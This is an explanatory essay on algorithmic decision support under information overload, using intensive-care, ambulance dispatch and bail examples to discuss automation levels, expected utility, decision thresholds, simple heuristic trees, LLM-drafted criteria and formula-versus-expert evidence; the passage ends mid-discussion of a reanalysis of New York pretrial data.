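# Algorithmic decision support under information overload: assisting or replacing human judgement

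## What are decision support and information overload?

A decision-support system is software that helps a person decide by filtering data, giving warnings, making predictions, ranking options or recommending an action. Hospitals, armed forces, emergency dispatchers and intelligence analysts use such systems because people in these jobs often have to act before they can read everything relevant. The idea grew out of research at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in the late 1950s on how organisations decide, and by the mid-1970s decision support had become its own field. Its early users were mostly managers. In 1987, for example, Texas Instruments completed a system that helped United Airlines assign aircraft to gates.

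A more urgent example is a nurse caring for two patients in an intensive-care unit at night. Alarms sound when a patient's heart rate, blood pressure or oxygen level crosses a limit. Laboratory results arrive on one screen, and the day team's notes are on another. One patient has a chest infection, and beside his name the hospital's software displays an estimate of the chance that he is developing sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs and can kill. The nurse has a few minutes to decide whether to call a doctor.

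The sepsis score is a modest kind of help. Similar software could order the blood tests or start an antibiotic without anyone's approval. Whether a hospital should allow this depends partly on what goes wrong when a person has too much to read.

### Overload and the inverted U

Information overload is the state in which more information arrives than a person can process in the time available, so that decisions get worse. Researchers have never agreed on one wording. Eppler and Mengis (2003), in *A Framework for Information Overload Research in Organizations*, reviewed 97 articles from accounting, marketing, organisation science and management information systems, and listed seven definitions. The one they call classic compares two quantities. Overload occurs when

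information-processing requirements > information-processing capacity,

and time can serve as the unit on both sides. If the nurse has ten minutes, and the alarms, results and notes need fifteen, she is five minutes short. Some researchers add the quality of the information, since ambiguous or unfamiliar items take more work than the same number of clear ones. Others go by how people feel, and look for stress and confusion. That last choice affects the evidence, because it leads to surveys and interviews rather than experiments, and a person can feel swamped while deciding perfectly well.

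The best-known claim in this field is that decisions improve with more information up to a point and then get worse, so a graph of decision quality against the amount of information forms an upside-down U. Harold Schroder, Michael Driver and Siegfried Streufert did the founding work in 1967. At first, each new fact helps. For example, a nurse who learns that a patient's blood pressure has been falling for two hours will decide better than one who knows only the current reading. Beyond that point, extra facts confuse the nurse and make it harder to set priorities and recall earlier facts.

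The evidence for the curve is mixed. Eppler and Mengis name several dissenters but regard the curve as "finally confirmed". Hwang, Lin and Lin, in *Information dimension, information overload and decision quality*, describe the experimental results as inconsistent. They pooled 31 experiments on predicting bankruptcy and found that decisions got worse when people received more diverse information, and also when they received the same information repeatedly. In some other experiments performance fell steadily as information increased, without rising first, and in others it did not change. Hospital staff mostly decide in groups, but there is little work on groups, as Jeff Mullins and Rajiv Sabherwal point out in the University of Arkansas's *How Information Volume and Member Characteristics Affect Group Decision Making*.

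Part of the apparent agreement comes from how overload is defined. One of the seven definitions that Eppler and Mengis collected, which they attribute to five works including the founding one of 1967, places the start of overload at the point where a person begins to use less of the information. This makes it true by definition that overload reduces the use of information. Studies can still test whether use peaks, and where.

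Eppler and Mengis draw the curve with decision accuracy on the vertical axis, but in the original theory, strategy peaks at a moderate load. Strategy is the ability to see a situation from several sides and connect one's responses to it. Streufert and Streufert (1982), in *Effects of Load Stressors on Performance in a Multidimensional Visual-Motor Task*, separate this from simple responding, where one signal calls for one set reaction. According to the later version of their theory, simple responding rises slowly as the load grows, climbs quickly just after strategy has begun to fail, and levels off at the limit of what the person can do.

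The researchers tested the idea on 25 men with a video game similar to Pac-Man. Each man steered a scoop through passages to collect squares while two, four, six or eight dots moved about at random. Hitting a dot counted as a simple error. Leaving squares behind counted as poor strategy, because he would lose points going back for them through empty passages. The researchers reported that load affected play in much the same way as it affects complex decisions. This was a small study of a game with nothing at stake, so it is weak evidence about hospitals, but the distinction between simple errors and poor strategy is useful. If the theory is right, an overloaded nurse may answer alarms faster than ever but stop asking whether the fever, falling blood pressure and confused speech are connected, and a manager who counted answered alarms would not notice the problem.

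It is reasonable to believe that information overload is real and does the most harm when people have to combine facts. Most of the research covers managers, accountants and shoppers, and the studies do not show at what point more information starts to worsen a night-shift nurse's decisions.

### Why a tool can add to the load

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon pointed out in 1971 that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He concluded that a computer reduces the demand on people's attention only if it takes in more of the information they used to receive than it puts out.

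The operations researcher Russell Ackoff had made a related complaint in the 1967 paper *Management Misinformation Systems*. He thought managers suffered more from too much irrelevant information than from too little relevant information, so systems should mainly filter and condense. Designers at the time assumed that managers lacked relevant information and built systems to supply more of it. Ackoff argued largely from experience and did not measure the problem. A good test of any new screen in an intensive-care unit is still whether it filters and condenses information.

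Suppose the nurse has ten minutes to do twelve minutes of reading, and the sepsis score takes another minute to read and interpret. If she trusts the score enough to skip four minutes of charts, her reading falls to nine minutes and she can finish. If she must still read everything, perhaps because the hospital will hold her responsible for what was in the charts, it rises to thirteen. Even an accurate score therefore reduces her overload only if it lets her skip enough other reading. Skipping the charts risks automation bias, which means accepting a system's output without checking it or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Frequent false warnings cause alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to warnings because there are many and most prove irrelevant.

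In *On the Role of Information Overload in Information Systems (IS) Success*, Roetzel and Fehrenbacher (2019) used a survey and interviews to study people who worked with a modern decision-support system. Overload was associated with poorer managerial performance. More surprisingly, higher system quality was associated with more overload. A survey cannot establish which caused which, and firms may give their best systems to the managers with the most data to handle. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that better systems automatically reduce overload.

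People can have too many options, just as they can have too much data. Military planners use the term "course of action" for a detailed option that includes its resources, timing and risks, and software can generate many of these. Ward (2023), in *Choice, Uncertainty, and Decision Superiority*, criticises some practitioners for treating a computer's superior processing as a reason to give people more courses of action whatever the situation. From a review of research on choice, Ward concludes that more information and choice make people more confident but can also make decisions harder and outcomes worse. The harm is smaller when people are familiar with the options and greater when the decision is difficult or complex. If that is right, asking users whether they feel better informed is a poor way to evaluate a tool.

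Ward's warning needs qualifying, because the data do not support a general rule that fewer options are better. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options*, combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found an average effect of virtually zero, with wide variation between studies. Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015), in *Choice overload*, analysed 99 observations and traced the variation to four factors: how complex the set of options is, how difficult the task is, how unsure people are of what they want, and what they are trying to achieve by looking. Much of this research concerns shoppers. A long list seems likely to hurt decisions in an emergency with unfamiliar options and little time, but that is an inference from the four factors, since nobody in these studies was choosing a treatment in an emergency.

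### From assisting to replacing

A hospital's use of its software can range from augmentation to replacement. Augmentation means that the person decides with the system's help; in experiments, it means that the person does better with the system than alone. Complementarity is a stricter standard, which requires the person and the system together to do better than either alone. Replacement means that the system decides and acts without a person judging the case.

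Most real systems lie somewhere in between, and "automation" covers the whole range. The US aviation regulator's design standard, *Automation* (FAA, 2003), defines it as a device or system that independently performs a function a human used to perform. A decision consists of several functions. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage a little or a lot. For the patient with the chest infection, the range looks roughly like this.

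| Stage | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Monitors display every reading and the nurse picks what to look at | Software selects a few readings and leaves out the rest |
| Analysing | Software plots the trend in blood pressure | Software combines all the readings into one sepsis risk |
| Choosing | Software lists the possible treatments | Software selects the antibiotic and the dose |
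| Acting | A pump delivers the drug after the nurse starts it | The pump starts by itself |

The choosing stage has a finer scale of ten levels, which goes back to work by Sheridan and William Verplank in the 1970s. At the first level, the nurse gets no help. Over the next three, the software offers a full list of treatments, then a short list, then a single recommendation. At the fifth, it carries out its recommendation if she approves. At the sixth, it gives her a limited time to veto the treatment before it goes ahead. At the seventh, it acts and then informs her. At the eighth, it informs her only if she asks, and at the ninth, only if its program calls for it. At the tenth, it acts without taking any account of her.

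People often call an arrangement safe because it has a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. This covers the fifth level of the ten-level scale but not the sixth. If the nurse is busy with her other patient when the recommendation appears, a sixth-level system starts the antibiotic anyway, while a fifth-level system does nothing until she approves it.

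One system can also automate some stages much more than others. The sepsis score automates most of the gathering and analysing but none of the choosing or acting. The nurse still decides, but she bases her decision on a number that software calculated from readings she may never see, and she may not look closely at a patient whose score stays low. Software that only "informs" has therefore already replaced some human judgement about what is relevant.

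Parasuraman and colleagues write that automation changes human activity rather than just replacing it. A nurse with a sepsis score, for example, spends part of her night checking scores, which takes different skills from watching patients. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore propose judging a design first by how it affects human performance, and then by its reliability and the harm from wrong decisions.

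The scheme has critics, and Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with automation researcher David Kaber that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions often fail in practice. A single scale also wrongly suggests that a person must lose control as a machine gains autonomy. A drug pump that holds a dose steady all night is highly automatic, yet the nurse sets the rate and can change it at any time. The stages and levels are much more reliable for describing what a given system does than for predicting how well it will work.

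### Questions of fact and questions of value

Researchers can check whether the patient has sepsis, though imperfectly, because no single test is conclusive and doctors who review the same records sometimes disagree. They can then count how often the nurse is wrong on her own, how often the software is wrong, and how often the nurse is wrong when she has the software's help. People can use these counts to argue for giving the software more of this work.

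Now suppose that the unit has one free bed and that two patients elsewhere in the hospital need it. One is more likely to survive if she gets it, and the other will die sooner without it. Software can estimate both patients' chances, and those estimates can be checked over many patients in much the same way as the sepsis score. But no later event will show whether a better chance of survival should count for more than greater urgency. An experiment could find that software applies a given rule faster and more consistently than a tired doctor, or that its choices match those of most people in a survey, but neither finding would show that the rule is a good one.

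Many decisions contain both kinds of question, and the value question is easy to overlook when it is built into a setting, such as the threshold for the sepsis alarm. If the hospital sets the threshold at a 10 per cent risk, and the estimates are accurate, the nurse will make nine needless calls for every real case among patients at exactly that risk. A higher threshold would interrupt doctors less often but miss more cases of sepsis. Better data can make the risk estimates more accurate, but somebody still has to decide whether one early treatment is worth nine needless calls, and probably did so long before the nurse came on shift.

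## How does a system turn a mass of data into a recommended action?

To recommend an action, the software filters and merges the data, estimates what is true, predicts the result of each option, scores the options and shows the user a few of them. The sepsis alarm uses a short version of this process because there are only two options, calling a doctor or not.

An ambulance dispatcher choosing a hospital for a critically ill patient draws on several sources of data. The ambulance transmits heart rate and oxygen readings, the crew types notes, hospitals report their free beds from time to time, and a map service supplies travel times. Each step in turning this data into a recommendation reduces its volume, and any step can remove information without the dispatcher noticing.

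### From raw data to predictions

The software first filters and merges the data. It matches records to the right patient, converts units and discards readings that look like faults. A heart rate of zero usually means an electrode has come loose, so a sensible filter discards it, but occasionally the heart really has stopped. Merging can hide how old the data are. If Hospital A reported its beds forty minutes ago and Hospital B two minutes ago, a screen that marks the beds at both as "free" makes the reports look equally current.

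The next step turns the data into probabilities. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, set out the standard method, Bayesian updating, in terms of odds. The odds of something are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, and new evidence changes them like this:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before it.

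The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the evidence is among people with the condition than among people without it. If one in ten patients like this one has sepsis, the odds are 1 to 9. A blood result that is six times as common in sepsis raises the odds to 6 to 9, a probability of 40 per cent. The user cannot see how accurate the starting figure was. If the software's designers took it from another hospital, and the true rate here is one in twenty, the screen will still show 40 per cent when the correct probability is 24 per cent.

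Prediction is harder than estimation because it concerns events that have not happened yet and mostly never will. A patient's high risk of dying does not mean that a given treatment would save him. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, point out that nobody can know in advance how much a treatment will help or harm one individual, so the figures have to come from groups of patients in trials. "Survival 0.80" is therefore an average over people who resembled this patient in the characteristics recorded. Hospital records can also mislead. If crews have always taken the sickest patients to the best hospital, its survival rate may look worse than a mediocre hospital's.

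### Scoring the options

To compare options with uncertain results, a system can give each possible outcome a number for how good it is, called its utility. It then multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability and adds up the results:

expected utility of an option = sum of (probability of each outcome × utility of that outcome).

As *Rational decision making in medicine* explains, expected utility theory counts the option with the highest total as the rational choice.

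Suppose Hospital A has a free intensive-care bed with probability 0.6. The patient's chance of survival there is 0.80 with a bed and 0.50 without one. Hospital B certainly has a bed, and his chance there is 0.70, perhaps because its specialists are less experienced. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the calculation is:

Hospital A: 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.68

Hospital B: 0.70

B is better by only two percentage points. A would be better if the chance of a bed there were above two-thirds, so the recommendation depends on an estimate of 0.6 that may come from a forty-minute-old report. The scoring also counts only survival, so a patient who lives with severe brain damage counts the same as one who walks out of the hospital.

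When options differ in several ways, designers often use a weighted sum instead:

score of an option = sum of (weight of each criterion × the option's score on it).

A system choosing a hospital for a stable patient might score each option on travel time, specialist staff and closeness to family, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If Hospital A scores 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, and Hospital B scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, their weighted totals are 0.65 and 0.70, so B wins. If the weights on travel time and staff are swapped, A wins by 0.71 to 0.62, although nothing about either hospital has changed. A weighted sum also lets a good score on one criterion make up for a terrible score on another, so designers need separate hard limits for anything that should rule an option out. Some weights express moral priorities, which raises problems that arithmetic can't resolve.

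People find it hard to state weights directly. The Analytic Hierarchy Process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, has them compare two criteria at a time on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). The method calculates the weights from these comparisons and checks the comparisons for contradictions. If travel time matters three times as much as staff, and staff twice as much as closeness to family, then travel time should matter six times as much as closeness. The consistency ratio divides the inconsistency in a person's answers by the inconsistency expected from random answers, and the usual limit is 0.1.

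This is hard even for trained people. Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026), in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, had ten pairs of law students choose and compare criteria for legal questions, and discarded 12 of the 20 resulting sets as invalid or inconsistent. Passing the consistency check does not prove that the weights are good, since someone who consistently overrates travel time will pass easily.

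Finally, the software shows the dispatcher one option, or perhaps three. "Recommended: Hospital B" does not show how narrow the margin was, which options a hard limit ruled out, or which were never considered. It would help to show the runner-up and the change in assumptions that would reverse the order, which here takes one extra line: "Hospital A is better if its chance of a bed is above 67 per cent."

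### When to act and when to keep looking

For a choice between treating and not treating, expected utility reduces to a simple rule, which the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published in 1975. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. Let B be the net benefit of treating someone who has it, and H the net harm of treating someone who does not. Treatment is better when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which rearranges to

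treat when p > H / (H + B).

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 per cent. A sepsis alarm set at 10 per cent reflects that trade-off. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives examples of a low and a high threshold. Doctors may treat malaria when it is not very likely, because it kills quickly, but want near certainty before they give chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on a lung.

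Doctors have not used the formula much. Nixon and colleagues blame the need to put numbers on every benefit and harm first, and suggest working backwards from the probability instead. In their example, a healthy 40-year-old woman has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and her chance of developing symptoms is about 6 per cent. Dividing 94 by 6 gives roughly 16, so antibiotics make sense only if failing to treat an infection that will cause symptoms is at least 16 times as bad as treating one that will not. They doubt that it is, and recommend waiting. This seems a better way to use the formula at a bedside, since most people can judge whether 16 times is far too high even if they could not have produced a figure themselves.

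The formula can also go wrong in a way that a user would never spot. It assumes that the probability of disease and the badness of its outcomes are separate quantities. But for a patient who has had one blood clot and takes a drug to prevent another, the disease in question is the second clot. Software that used the risk of a second clot as the probability of disease, and then again in the damage from leaving it untreated, would count the same clots twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues avoid this by treating the diagnosis as certain and setting a threshold for the risk of another clot:

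threshold risk = risk of harm from the drug / proportion of clots that the drug prevents.

If the drug causes serious bleeding in 2 patients out of 100 and prevents 80 per cent of clots, the threshold is 2.5 per cent. It doubles to 5 per cent for a patient who thinks a serious bleed is twice as bad as a clot.

The dispatcher has a further option, which is to phone Hospital A and ask about the bed. If it is free, she sends the patient there. If it is not, she sends him to B. Before she picks up the phone, his chance of survival under this plan is

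0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.76.

Her best choice without the call was B, with an expected utility of 0.70. The value of information is the expected utility of the best choice after learning something, minus that of the best choice now, so the value of the call is 0.06. She should call only if the delay lowers the patient's chance of survival by less than six percentage points. If each minute lowers it by one point, she should make a three-minute call but not an eight-minute one.

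The call is worth this much because the choice was close. If the chance of a bed had been 0.9, she would have gone to A without the call, and calling would have added only 0.02. It would also have added 0.02 if the chance had been 0.2, when she would have gone to B without it. Once she knows whether A has a bed, a second report on it adds nothing, nor does any other fact that would leave her choice unchanged, however accurate. The calculation assumes that Hospital A answers correctly and that nobody takes the bed while the ambulance is on its way.

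Pauker and Kassirer applied the same reasoning to medical tests in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. Suppose an exercise test would put the probability of heart disease at 98 per cent if the result were abnormal and at 76 per cent if it were normal. A doctor who would treat at 76 per cent would treat after either result, so she has no reason to order the test for that decision, even though it would give her more data.

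### Rules, predictors and optimisers

Four kinds of system carry out these steps, and they differ in where the recommendation comes from and how much of it a user can trace.

| Kind of system | Source of the recommendation | What a user can trace |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | If-then statements by experts | Every rule that applied |
| Trained predictor | Patterns in past cases | The inputs and the score, but often not how the inputs combined |
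| Optimiser | A search for the plan that scores highest on a formula | The formula and the limits, though rarely why one plan narrowly beat another |
| Large language model (LLM) | A model trained on text, which reads documents and writes an answer | The steps it writes down, but not where the judgements in them came from |

The classic rule-based system is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics for serious bacterial infections. It contained several hundred rules. A typical rule treated a certain combination of a bacterium's shape, reaction to a laboratory stain and growth pattern as moderate evidence for a particular organism. A doctor could ask how the program had reached a conclusion, and it would display the rules it had used. MYCIN never entered routine care. Rule-based systems are easy to inspect but laborious to maintain, because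 somebody has to write and update every rule. They can also fail on a case that nobody foresaw, since it may match none of the rules.

A trained predictor, which the sepsis score can be, replaces the expert's rules with a calculation fitted to past cases. An optimiser starts from the scoring step instead. Its designers write an objective function, a formula that defines which outcomes are better, and the software searches for the plan with the highest value. This is useful when there are too many plans to compare by hand, as with ten patients and ten beds, which allow 3,628,800 different assignments. An optimiser gives no weight to anything its designers left out of the formula. If they forgot to include travel time, it may send a patient across the county for a trivial gain in survival.

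Working systems often combine the types. A predictor might estimate survival chances, while an optimiser assigns the beds and a few hand-written rules block unsafe plans.

### Trees that ignore most of the data

Fast-and-frugal trees seriously challenge the idea, suggested above, that a good system should use as much data as it can process. *Active learning with human heuristics* defines them by three features: a tree contains only a few questions, usually three; each question appears once; and every answer either settles the case or leads to the next question, with at least one answer to each question settling the case.

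The best-known example comes from a Michigan hospital, where doctors had to decide which patients with chest pain should go to the coronary care unit. *The power of simplicity* reports that they sent about 90 per cent of them because they feared lawsuits, although only about 25 per cent needed it. The unit became overcrowded and care got worse. The hospital then tried a chart of some 50 probabilities, used with a pocket calculator. This allocated patients better than the doctors had, but the doctors disliked using a tool they did not understand. Two researchers replaced it with a tree of three questions. A patient with a particular change in the heart tracing goes to the unit. Otherwise, a patient whose main complaint is not chest pain goes to a regular bed. Anyone else goes to the unit if they have at least one of a short list of other risk factors, and to a regular bed if they have none.

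Such trees can be surprisingly accurate. Phillips, Neth and colleagues tested them on ten real datasets in *FFTrees* (2017) and found that they predicted about as well as regression and random forests (which combine the votes of many larger trees). Chen, Fu and colleagues reported in *Applications of Psychological Science for Actionable Analytics* (2018) that trees of five lines or fewer beat the leading methods of the time at predicting which parts of a program contain faults.

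The trees do not always outperform other models. According to Phillips's conference slides, *useR2017 pres*, they do well when a few pieces of evidence are highly informative and the errors in the evidence tend to occur together, because a fourth or fifth item then mostly repeats the errors of the first three. They do badly when there are many weak clues with independent errors, because the errors partly cancel out and a model that adds up all the clues gains from each one. A tree of three questions also cannot read a scan or a page of notes.

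A simple tree that only matches a complex model is still useful to somebody short of time. The 2025 paper *Learning Treatment Allocations with Risk Control Under Partial Identifiability* uses these trees to choose treatments partly because some patients can then skip tests that would not affect the decision. *Translating predictive models into clinical practice*, which develops a tree for predicting confusion after surgery, selects the version with fewer questions whenever several versions perform about equally well. However, a tree that reaches a decision early ignores all the later questions. Some heart attacks cause breathlessness and no chest pain, and the Michigan tree sends such a patient to a regular bed unless the heart tracing reveals the attack. A doctor can see this weakness by looking at the tree for ten seconds, but not by looking at the 50 probabilities for that long.

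### Language models that draft the options

Rules, predictors, optimisers and trees all need facts in coded form. If the ambulance crew types that the patient's daughter says he stopped taking his blood thinners last week, most of them cannot use the note unless somebody has created a field for it. An LLM can read the note, connect it with a discharge letter and suggest an option that no designer had listed. It can also write a fluent explanation of its advice, but *DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) warns that models often construct such explanations after the fact, so the explanations may have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

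Their remedy is to make the model write out the steps. It lists the possible actions and the relevant attributes of each, weights the attributes, drops those with low weights, totals the rest and picks the action with the highest score. On 200 medical triage cases, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was 79 per cent accurate with this method and 69 per cent accurate with the best simpler one. Accuracy here means agreement with an instruction about which priority to follow, such as fairness. It does not measure whether patients would have done better.

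Three people then checked 80 worked cases step by step and found most errors in the weighting and filtering. In one triage case, the model calculated totals of 1.26 and 1.17 but recommended the option with 1.17, an error a reader can catch. In another, it left out that one patient was already prepared for surgery, and a reader could not have seen the omission from the finished table. Chen and colleagues note that early mistakes carry forward and stress gathering the facts well, but their figures suggest that the later steps matter at least as much. Accuracy was 68 per cent when a small model did all the work. It rose to 77 per cent when GPT-4o took over the later steps, and to 79 per cent when GPT-4o gathered the facts as well.

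Making a model follow a formal method can also reduce its accuracy. Han and colleagues had four models use the Analytic Hierarchy Process on 60 legal questions with known answers. Llama 3, a small model from Meta, fell from 68.3 to 53.3 per cent. GPT-4o-mini improved from 73.3 to 78.3 per cent, a gain of three questions, and reached 81.7 per cent when several copies shared the work. These are weak models by 2026 standards, and stronger ones may well follow the procedure more reliably.

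A sensible list of criteria is poor evidence that the recommendation based on it is right. GPT-4o-mini's criteria resembled the law students' most often when it worked through the method in separate turns, according to another LLM that compared them. But its accuracy with that approach was 70 per cent, lower than when it answered the question directly.

The weights that LLMs give to criteria can be biased or inconsistent. *CritLens* (2026), a tool that drafts criteria and weights for choices such as which printer to buy, includes human review because the order of the items and the length of the text tend to affect how LLMs compare two items. *Doc2AHP* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) groups the paragraphs of about twenty expert documents by meaning, turns the groups into criteria and has several LLM agents compare them. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote the comparisons directly on its own, it passed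 the consistency check 88.57 per cent of the time. *Doc2AHP* passed every time because ordinary optimisation code adjusts the weights until they fit together.

That repair is useful, but it removes contradictions from the weights whether or not the original comparisons made sense, so a perfect pass rate is not evidence that the documents support the weights. The better evidence is that *Doc2AHP* ranked the best candidates nearer the top than two rival methods did in five of six tests, although these involved films, hotels and beers. Wu and colleagues accept that building the criteria takes longer than asking an LLM for an answer, but argue that high-stakes decisions justify the wait. A dispatcher with a patient in the ambulance cannot wait, so somebody would have to draft and check the criteria and weights beforehand, leaving the LLM only to read the crew's notes.

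## Do algorithms choose better or faster than people?

Drafting criteria and weights in advance is worth the effort only if the resulting recommendations are better or faster than the dispatcher's own. Psychologists have compared formulas with experts since the 1950s, and when both predict from the same facts, the formula is usually at least as accurate. The evidence on speed is newer and more limited. Software can write options hundreds of times faster than people, but somebody still has to check them, which reduces the time saved.

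### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' forecasts with those of simple statistical formulas. Clinical psychologists made most of the expert forecasts, which covered outcomes such as academic success, violence and reoffending. According to the psychologists Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the experts had.

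Later reviews found much the same. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative efficiency of informal (subjective, impressionistic) and formal (mechanical, algorithmic) prediction procedures*, reviewed 136 studies and concluded that the formula was almost always at least as good as the expert. In 2000 Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis. Where the two are equally accurate, a busy hospital might still prefer the formula because it takes almost no time and works equally well at any hour.

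*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a typical case, a test of how well graduate students' performance could be predicted in the University of Oregon's psychology department. A formula combined each applicant's test score, college grades and college selectivity. Its results had a correlation of 0.38 with the ratings that teaching staff later gave the students, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19, although Dawes could check those for only 23 of the 111 students.

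A dean objected to figures like these, saying that "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied that a correlation of 0.4 accounts for 16 per cent of the variation in the ratings, while one of 0.2 accounts for only 4 per cent, and that nobody had shown that the rest could be predicted. The formula was the better guide, but its ranking would often have been wrong about a particular applicant.

### Why a crude formula does well

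A formula always gives the same answer to the same case, while people often judge identical information differently the second time. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg showed in 1970 that this inconsistency makes judgements less accurate. He asked 29 clinicians to say from personality-test scores whether psychiatric patients were neurotic or psychotic, and built a statistical model of each clinician's judgements. For 26 of the 29, the model was more accurate than the clinician it imitated. A model of this kind contains no knowledge that the clinician lacks, but it applies the clinician's usual rule consistently.

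The loss from inconsistency is easy to calculate if the variation is random and unrelated to the outcome:

accuracy of the judgements = accuracy of the person's usual rule × correlation between the judgements and that rule.

If a doctor's usual rule correlates 0.50 with the outcome, and her judgements correlate 0.70 with the rule, her judgements will correlate only 0.35 with the outcome. She could be nearly a third less accurate than her rule even if all her beliefs about medicine are correct.

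Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan then asked how good the rule itself had to be. They put all the inputs on a common scale and drew 10,000 sets of weights at random for each task. They kept only the direction of each input, so that better grades, for example, always counted in a student's favour. They also tried giving every input the same weight. Dawes reports these correlations with the true outcome:

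| Task | People | Models of those people | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later staff ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
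| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

Random weights did about as well as the models of the people, so those models worked mostly because they were consistent and counted each input in the right direction, not because they weighted the inputs skilfully. Equal weights did better than either, and beat the fitted weights in three of the four tasks where Dawes could compare them.

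Equal weights do well partly because large changes in the weights often make little difference to the ranking. If X and Y are two unrelated inputs on the same scale, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. Fitted weights also reflect chance patterns in the data. Dawes says they need at least 15 or 20 cases per input to do better than equal weights. The grade data covered 90 students with ten inputs each, which is too few. Fitted weights did better on the psychiatric data, which covered 861 patients with 11 scores each.

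This is consistent with the earlier hospital example, in which swapping two weights changed the recommendation, because two formulas can rank hundreds of cases almost identically and still disagree about a close pair. Weights also matter more when options that do well on one criterion tend to do badly on another. If hospitals with more specialists tend to be further away, so that the two inputs have a correlation of −0.5, the correlation between the two totals drops from 0.80 to 0.50. An admissions office can often use equal weights, but a dispatcher choosing between a near hospital and a good one has to decide how much distance and quality should each count.

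Experts are still needed to choose the inputs, even when a statistical formula combines them better than the experts do. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, recorded what they saw, and rated how severe each case was. The overall ratings had almost no relationship with how long the patients lived, but a statistical combination of the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival.

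### The New York bail study

Bail decisions are a stronger test than student grades because they affect people's liberty, and courts make enough of them to train a modern predictor. A New York judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, based largely on whether the judge expects that person to return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on cases heard in New York City between 2008 and 2013. It combined many decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and used only information available to the judge at the hearing.

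In a working paper, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) estimated that an algorithm could cut missed court appearances by up to about a quarter without increasing the number of people jailed, or reduce the number jailed by up to about 42 per cent without increasing missed appearances. They found similar results in a national dataset and concluded that judges tend to react to noise as if it were a signal.

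These figures come from a simulation, and the data have a serious gap because researchers can see whether a defendant missed court only if a judge released him. For example, a judge might jail a man with a clean record who says in court that he is leaving the state. The algorithm would release him because his file suggests low risk. If researchers assume he would have behaved like released men with similar files, they will overestimate how well the algorithm performs.

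Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges. Within a given court and shift, cases are assigned to judges almost at random. For example, lenient judges might release 90 out of 100 defendants, and strict judges 80 out of another 100. The researchers know how the 90 defendants released by the lenient judges behaved, and they let the algorithm choose ten of them to jail. If fewer of the remaining 80 miss court than of the 80 released by the strict judges, the algorithm has chosen better than the strict judges did.

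This check requires no guesses about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, but it covers only decisions to jail more people than the lenient judges would. The estimate of 42 per cent fewer people in jail does require such guesses, because it involves releasing defendants whom judges had jailed. It is therefore less certain than the finding that the algorithm ranks defendants better.

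Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) reanalyzed the same records in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, using a method that gives judges more benefit of the doubt. They tested whether any private information, combined with a judge's own view of how bad it is to jail someone needlessly, could explain the judge's decisions. If not, the judge must have been misjudging risk.

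The method puts an upper limit on the share of jailed defendants who would have missed court if released. Take a group of defendants of similar age and the same race whose files suggest a low risk. Suppose lenient judges jail 10 per cent of the group, and another 15 per cent go free and miss court. Even if everyone in jail would have missed court, at most 25 per cent of the group would have. Now suppose a stricter judge jails 30 per cent of such defendants, and 12 per cent of her group go free and miss court. Then at most 13 per cent of her group were jailed and would have missed court, which is 43 per cent of those she jailed. If she also releases defendants of the same age and race with worse files, and half of them miss court, she has released riskier people than those she jailed from the low-risk group.

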